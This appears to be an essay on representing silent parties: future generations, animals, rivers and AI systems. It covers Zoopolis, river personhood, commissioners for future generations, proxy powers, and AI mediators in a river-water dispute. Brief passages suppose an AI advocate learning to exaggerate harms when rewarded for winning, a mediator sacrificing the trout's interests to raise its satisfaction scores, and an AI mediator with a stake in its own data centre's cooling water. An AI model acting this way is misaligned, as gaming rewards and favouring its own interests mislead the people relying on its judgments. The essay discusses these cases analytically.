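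Jensen (2017), in *Future Generations in Democracy*, asks what representatives for the unborn would add to ordinary democracy, and argues that their supporters overlook three problems: such representatives violate political equality, may distort deliberation and undermine the autonomy of people alive now. Jensen prefers impartial deliberation that considers everyone's interests, with institutions to support it. By contrast, Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, use the all-affected principle to justify proxies.

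The drawbacks Jensen describes are serious if the proxy has a vote, because whoever casts it has more power than other citizens, but much smaller if the proxy can only speak. Relying on consideration without a proxy leaves nobody with the job of noticing when it fails. The Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025) reports that existing democracies provide better for later generations than autocracies do in areas such as forests and public finances, but have a built-in bias towards the short term.

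Santos Campos (2020) denies that anyone can represent future people politically, but argues that representing children would bring in many of the same interests, because children already belong partly to the future. Representing children works less well for harms that take two centuries to appear. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, suggest that beings who expected to live for millennia would have selfish reasons to care about such harms, but might still invest mainly in things that benefit only themselves.

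### Animals as citizens and neighbours

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that animals need a political theory as well as a moral one. They think all animals that can feel have basic rights, such as a right not to be killed or confined for human use, and that people's other duties to animals depend on how the animals live.

Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that cows and dogs should be fellow citizens, because people brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it. They draw on work about people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can take part in decisions with help from someone who knows them well. Someone who knows a cow can similarly learn which company and pasture she prefers. They argue that wild animals should have something like sovereignty over their territory. Animals that live among people without belonging to them, such as pigeons and urban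 foxes, would be secure residents without the full benefits or duties of citizens.

On this theory, the wild trout need people in the valley to treat the river as the trout's home, as one country must respect a neighbour downstream, but they don't need a vote on the water plan. That fits wild animals better than citizenship does. Somebody would still have to negotiate for the trout, though, because they can't send diplomats. Critics also object that a population of trout doesn't govern itself as a sovereign people does. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that wild animals manage their own lives competently and mostly avoid people, and that this is enough for sovereignty.

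Alasdair Cochrane would instead include all sentient animals in one political community, with dedicated representatives in the legislature. Both theories support a proxy in the river case. Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's, the proxy would mainly defend the trout's habitat, while under Cochrane's it could also ask people to treat a fish disease that humans did not cause.

### Guardians for rivers

In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that natural objects should have legal rights and guardians appointed by courts, an idea he returned to in *Should Trees Have Standing* (2010). Courts already appointed guardians for people who could not manage their own affairs, and a company has rights although it can speak only through people. Stone wanted a river's guardian, for example, to be able to sue in the river's name. The court would then consider the damage to the river as well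 as to the people who use it, and any compensation would go towards restoring the river.

Stone hoped to influence a US Supreme Court case about a ski resort that Disney planned in a Californian valley. The court ruled against the Sierra Club, an environmental group, because it had not claimed that the resort would harm its own members. Justice William Douglas cited Stone in dissent and argued that the valley itself should be able to sue, but the court did not adopt this idea. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to a national park in 1978.

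New Zealand went further with the Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, which settled a long dispute between the government and the Māori people of the Whanganui River. The act makes the river a legal person, from the mountains to the sea. Two people jointly hold an office called Te Pou Tupua and speak and act for the river. The government nominates one, and the Māori groups with interests in the river nominate the other. The settlement also created a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

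The guardians can take part in planning decisions and go to court, but they have no veto. The act did not change existing water rights, so a hydroelectric scheme can still divert water from the upper river. Morris and Peng's *Beyond Human Values* presents the Whanganui as an example of durable representation and describes how the local port got permission to dredge in 2025, under a procedure that had to address the river's legal standing. That shows the guardians have a secure place in the process, but it is weaker evidence that they have made the river healthier.

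In the same year, a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand tried something similar with much less preparation. It declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and appointed serving officials as their guardians. Morris and Peng point out that the same administration had failed to control pollution in the rivers for decades. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling four months later, partly because of concerns about liability.

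Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets anyone bring a claim on nature's behalf. Morris and Peng cite a count of at least twelve cases between 2008 and 2016, nine of which succeeded. Because anyone can act as nature's representative, it is harder for an industry to capture that role, but people with opposite views of what nature needs can all claim to speak for it.

### Commissioners for future generations

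Three countries have set up an office to look after people who do not exist yet.

| Office | Powers | Results | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, from 2001 | Comment on bills, demand information, ask committees to wait for an opinion | Influence over urgent bills, which a delay could defeat | Parliament left the post empty from 2006 and abolished it in 2010 |
| Hungary, from 2008 | Investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop, go to court, comment on bills | Investigated hundreds of complaints, mostly about the environment | A new constitution made the commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012 |
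| Wales, from 2016 | Advise and review public bodies, which must respond publicly to recommendations | Opposed a motorway that the government later cancelled | A second commissioner took over in 2023 |

Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, had no formal veto. But he had the right to ask for time, and because a budget has a deadline, that right came close to a veto. Members of parliament complained that he interfered in their work, and they never appointed a successor.

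Hungary's deputy commissioner has less independence than the original office had, but future generations still have legal protection that does not depend on one official. The constitution protects natural resources for them. In 2018 Hungary's president referred a bill to the Constitutional Court that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit, and the court used this protection to strike it down.

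The Welsh commissioner can't block decisions, and the office's influence is hard to measure. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, and the first minister rejected the road in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental effects, so he might have reached the same decision without her.

The office with the power to delay laws was left vacant after five years, while the one that can only recommend has lasted longest. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin notes that voters tend to resist extending the vote because new voters dilute their power. Politicians might object to a strong commissioner for the same reason, and the unborn cannot campaign to save the post. But three cases are too few to establish this, especially as Hungary was rewriting its whole constitution.

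### A hearing, a vote or a veto

A coordinating system could give the fish's proxy several kinds of power. In the river case, if the farmers, the town and the future residents count in full and each unit of fish welfare is worth 0.01 of a human unit, the weighted total is 9.92 for medium draw and 8.02 for low draw.

| Power of the fish's proxy | Result |
|---|---|
| A hearing | Medium draw, unless the proxy persuades the others to give the fish a weight above 0.2 |
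| Votes in proportion to what is at stake | Medium draw |
| One vote, like every other party | Low draw |
| A veto over severe harm only | Medium draw |
| A veto over any loss | Low draw |

The right to be heard is the easiest power to grant, and its effect depends on who listens. If the farmers and the town decide alone, a good speech might make them care just enough about the fish to choose medium draw over high, as the television series did.

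In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people votes in proportion to how much a decision affects them. In a choice between medium and low draw, the farmers would then cast 5 votes for medium, while the future residents would cast 3 for low and the fish 0.1 for low. The town would cast none because it gains equally from both plans. Voting this way always gives the same result as adding up the weighted figures, so it is no fairer to the fish than the weight the designer has chosen for them. If each party has one vote instead, low draw wins by two votes to one, although the fish have almost nothing at stake by the designer's figures.

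Angell and Huseby also consider a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, under which everyone has the same total voting power and chooses how to spread it over many decisions. The fish's proxy could ignore parking and street lighting and save its votes for the few decisions that matter to the fish, such as those about water. How much this would help depends on how many votes the fish have altogether.

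If the fish's proxy can veto any loss to them, the weight given to their interests doesn't matter. The fish lose 8 under medium draw, so the proxy can block it whether the weight is 0.01 or 1. In *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*, Otten defends a narrower veto that lets representatives outside the legislature block laws that would seriously harm future people. A similar rule for the fish would block high draw (−40) and allow medium (−8). The designer would then have to decide what counts as serious harm, and that choice matters as much as the weight did.

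The proxy might also trade away a veto. The farmers could offer to plant shade trees along the bank in return for medium draw, which might leave the fish better off. But the farmers could also offer a donation to the proxy's employer, and the fish couldn't tell whether a trade was made for their benefit or the employer's.

A veto can only block changes, so if the farmers already have a legal right to high draw, the proxy can't use one to help the fish. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, proposes letting offices for future generations introduce laws but not delay or block them. Such an office could propose low draw, but the voters' representatives would still decide, so it could not protect Ana from a majority that wanted the water. For irreparable damage, such as salt in the groundwater, the case for Otten's narrower veto is stronger.

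Any of these powers works better if it refers to something people can measure. Morris and Peng contrast the Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Protocol had measurable targets and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and levels of the main chemicals have fallen. The Convention's members set twenty vague targets with no effective means of enforcement, and by 2020 they had fully met none of them. For the trout, "no pumping when the river is above 20°C" would be easier to enforce than "respect the river".

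### One AI system or two

Software makes it easy to give one system every job. The same AI could mediate between the farmers and the town, estimate the harm to the fish and argue on their behalf.

Human mediators debated a similar question in 1981. Lawrence Susskind argued that a mediator in an environmental dispute should accept responsibility for the interests of people who are not at the table, including future generations. Joseph Stulberg replied that this would destroy the mediator's neutrality. Parties tell a mediator things they would not tell an opponent, such as the least they would accept. Farmers negotiating over river water, for example, would stop being frank with a mediator if they knew it also represented the trout.

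Combining the jobs is risky for the trout too. The Habermas Machine picks the statement that its participants are likely to rank highest. If developers judged a water mediator similarly, by how satisfied the farmers and the town were, it could improve its score by giving up whatever the trout needed, because the trout can't rate it.

Courts often separate the job of speaking for someone from the job of deciding. In a custody dispute, a judge may appoint a guardian to speak for the child, then decide after hearing from the guardian and the parents. If an AI coordinator heard from separate AI advocates in the same way, anyone could see what the advocate for a stream's trout asked for, what the coordinator refused and why. Every stream could have its own advocate, because running another copy of an AI model costs little compared with hiring a human guardian.

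But an advocate that tries to win may exaggerate. If its developers reward it for getting more water, it may learn to estimate the harm from high draw at 80 instead of 40. The mediator therefore needs evidence from someone else, such as the biologists who tag the fish. The advocate and the mediator may also be less independent than they look. If both run on the same model, and its training text rarely mentions trout, the mediator may miss the same things the advocate does.

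Susskind was right that someone must raise the interests of absent parties, but Stulberg was also right that the mediator shouldn't fight for them. A mediator can tell the parties that a deal would harm trout and that nobody has spoken for the fish, then wait for an advocate before closing the deal, without taking the trout's side.

### Who writes the proxy's instructions

The trout's advocate will do what its instructions and training lead it to do, so the people who design them have power over it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises an analysis of this problem by the institute's director, Seth Baum. He shows that designers can rig standing by leaving out groups that disagree with them, measurement by asking loaded questions, and aggregation by counting some people's values more than others'. The result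 may look democratic in the way a sham election does, such as Nazi Germany's 1938 referendum on annexing Austria, where the ballot had a much larger circle for "yes" than for "no".

Outsiders can also interfere, for example by pressuring the designers or feeding a learning system misleading data. Baum thinks some manipulation is good, and gives the campaign for women's suffrage as an example. So the designers need an ethical view about which influences to allow, because simply forbidding people from influencing the procedure isn't enough.

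Silent parties are especially easy to misuse because they cannot contradict anyone who claims to speak for them. A water company could pay for a trout advocate that relies only on studies of unusually hardy trout. A group that wants the farms to close for other reasons could pay for one that finds every plan intolerable. Appointing the advocate jointly, as on the Whanganui, would make both kinds of capture harder. So would publishing the advocate's instructions and letting other people challenge its claims, as Ecuador lets anyone sue on nature's behalf.

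Users may still object that the designers are imposing their own ethics. Many people in the valley may think fish don't matter, and a company that builds in a weight of 0.3 has overruled them. Leaving the fish out also imposes an ethical view, but that doesn't give the company the authority to choose. The system's purpose matters. A farmer who hires an AI agent to sell his crops can reasonably expect it to bargain for him, as a lawyer would. A system that divides up a public river affects people who never chose it, so a public body should set the weight, perhaps with advice from a citizens' panel like Birch's.

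Morris and Peng propose to leave more of the choice to users by training models on environmental data as well as people's ratings. The data would include sensor measurements and estimates of the damage a product does over its lifetime. Someone who asked such a model how to raise profits would see the effects on water and wildlife alongside the financial ones before deciding. This would help users without being very intrusive. But Morris and Peng acknowledge that someone still has to make value judgments to combine such different measures into one training signal. One reader objected that it is unclear what the Earth wants, or whether it wants to change or stay the same.

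### When the AI has something to gain

If AI systems have moral standing, an AI mediator may be an interested party. Suppose a dispute is over how much water to draw, and a high draw would supply cooling water to the data centre that runs the mediator. A human judge who owned shares in that data centre would have to withdraw from the case.

The farmers could ask for a different AI system, but it might run in the same building or come from the same company. They could have people decide instead, but people have an interest in every dispute between humans and AI systems, as they do in every dispute between humans and fish. A mixed panel that publishes its reasons might be the best anyone can do. Giving AI systems votes would also raise the problem of copies again. Goldstein and Salib generally want to adapt democracy to include AIs, but they warn that this problem could break it.

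It is also unclear who should speak for an AI system. Its own statements are weak evidence of its interests, and its developer would be a poor proxy because the developer earns money from the system's work. An outside guardian would avoid that conflict of interest but would have to rely on the developer for most of the evidence. *Multi-species justice*, from the United Nations Development Programme, raises the question of who could represent robots or AI if they became sentient, but does not answer it.

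### What developers and governments have published

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and character the company wants them to have. When a request might cause harm, Claude should weigh many considerations, including the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally. Anthropic does not rank these considerations or give them weights, so a reader can't tell, for example, how much water Claude would leave in a river for trout.

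Under the constitution, when Claude negotiates for one person, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent that side's interests. Lawyers work in much the same way. If Claude acted for the farmers, it should not lie about the trout, but someone else would have to argue for the trout. Anthropic is also deeply uncertain whether Claude itself has moral standing, and asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period.

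Morris and Peng compare an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution with Ecuador's. They object that Anthropic writes and enforces its constitution alone, and that outsiders have no formal way to contest it. The objection is fair and would hold even if the company's views about animals were correct.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, starts from OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity. Under the December 2025 version, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the document itself. It may not enforce morality on its own initiative, or seek computing power or its own survival as an end. A model that followed these rules would not favour the data centre in the river case, and would not advocate for the trout unless asked. Unlike Anthropic's constitution, the Model Spec has no general instruction to weigh the interests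 of animals or future people.

Governments have written even less about animals in their rules for AI. The European Union's AI Act gives them no protection of their own, although a voluntary 2025 code for developers of general-purpose models mentions non-human welfare among its examples of risk. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics refers to animal welfare in its preamble. The United Nations advisory body on AI left animals out of its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Future people have had more attention. UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, together with an agreement on digital technology, but the declaration isn't legally binding and gives nobody a veto.

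In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart found only one country, Serbia, whose AI guidelines express concern for animals' wellbeing. The guidelines, from 2023, recognise that animals can suffer and call for AI systems to be in harmony with the wellbeing of both animals and people. Stewart wants the UN advisory body to include representatives for animals, but that body has finished its final report, so any such seats would now have to be on a successor.

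He also points out that the European Union already has a legal basis for doing more, because its treaties require it to pay "full regard" to the welfare of animals, as sentient beings, when it makes policy on technological development. Stewart would use this to amend the AI Act so that developers had to assess risks to animals and could not sell systems that directly make animals suffer. Under that rule, the company that built the valley's water system would have to estimate the harm to the trout before anyone switched it on.
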